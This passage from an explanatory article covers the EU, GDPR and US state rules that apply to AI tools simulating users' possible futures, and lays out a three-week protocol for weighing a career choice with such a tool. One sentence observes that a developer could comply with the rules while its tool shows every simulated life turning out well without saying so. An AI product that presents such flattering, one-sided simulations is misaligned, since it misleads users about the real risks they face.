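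Providers must mark generated content in a form that software can detect. ComplianceHub.wiki reports that systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to do this. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, otherwise did not change the substance of these duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but those rules probably don't cover a tool that people use privately to think about their careers. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

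A developer could follow all these rules without telling the user that every simulated life turns out well.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the photographs, voice recordings and questionnaire answers that users give these tools. Faces and voices get the extra protection given to biometric data only when someone processes them to identify a person, and ageing a portrait doesn't require that. Answers about health or religion always get extra protection. A user can withdraw her consent and ask the company to delete her data, and the company would need a separate legal basis to put her face in an advertisement. These rights protect her likeness better than her judgement. Regulators do enforce the GDPR. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

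American rules vary by state. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. The law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship over many conversations, so a single seven-minute session might fall outside it. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets individuals sue over violations.

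### A protocol for one career choice

No law requires a developer to help users find out what they want, but a careful user could combine several of the safeguards herself. The table shows how the woman choosing between medicine and engineering might do so, using a tool whose developer gains nothing from her choice. Researchers have not tested the procedure as a whole, and the times are estimates.

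| Stage | What she does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Writes down her choice, how sure she is and why. Lists what she cares about, including things she would never see, and adds at least one option beyond the original two. | 20 minutes |
| Day 1 | Reads a page of published statistics on each career, under the same headings. Answers a short quiz and chooses again. | 40 minutes |
| Day 2 | Meets three doctors and three engineers for seven minutes each, in an order set by tossing a coin. For each career, one life goes well, one is ordinary and one goes badly. After each, spends three minutes asking whether the same story would have persuaded her about the other career. | 60 minutes |
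| Day 2 | Chooses again and names the facts that mattered most. | 10 minutes |
| Following weeks | Speaks to two people who trained as doctors and two who trained as engineers, including one from each pair who left. | 2 hours |
| Day 23 | Writes down what she remembers wanting on day 1, checks it against her notes and chooses for the last time. | 20 minutes |

If the option she added on day 1 still interests her after she has read about it, it should also get three simulated lives and two interviews, which would take another hour and a half.

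Suppose she leans towards engineering on day 1, still does after reading the statistics, and switches to medicine after the simulations. If she can name a fact that changed her mind, such as how soon junior doctors start to treat patients, she should check it against a published source and ask the real doctors about it. If she can name only the porch and the warm voice, she should treat the switch as provisional. If she prefers engineering again on day 23, the simulations' influence has probably faded, though the interviews could also have changed her mind, so she should write down her choice after each interview.

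If one in three simulated lives goes badly, that may overstate or understate the risk in either career. The developer should therefore show the real rate of bad outcomes beside the simulations, and the user should judge the risk by that rate, not by her impression of the six lives.

The whole procedure takes four and a half hours over about three weeks, plus the time needed to find four people willing to talk. The life-path trial took participants 30 to 40 minutes. Many users would give up, as most did in the exercise app trial, although four and a half hours is very little compared with the years of training either career requires. Someone in a hurry could save more than an hour by skipping the simulations, which would be better than cancelling the interviews.
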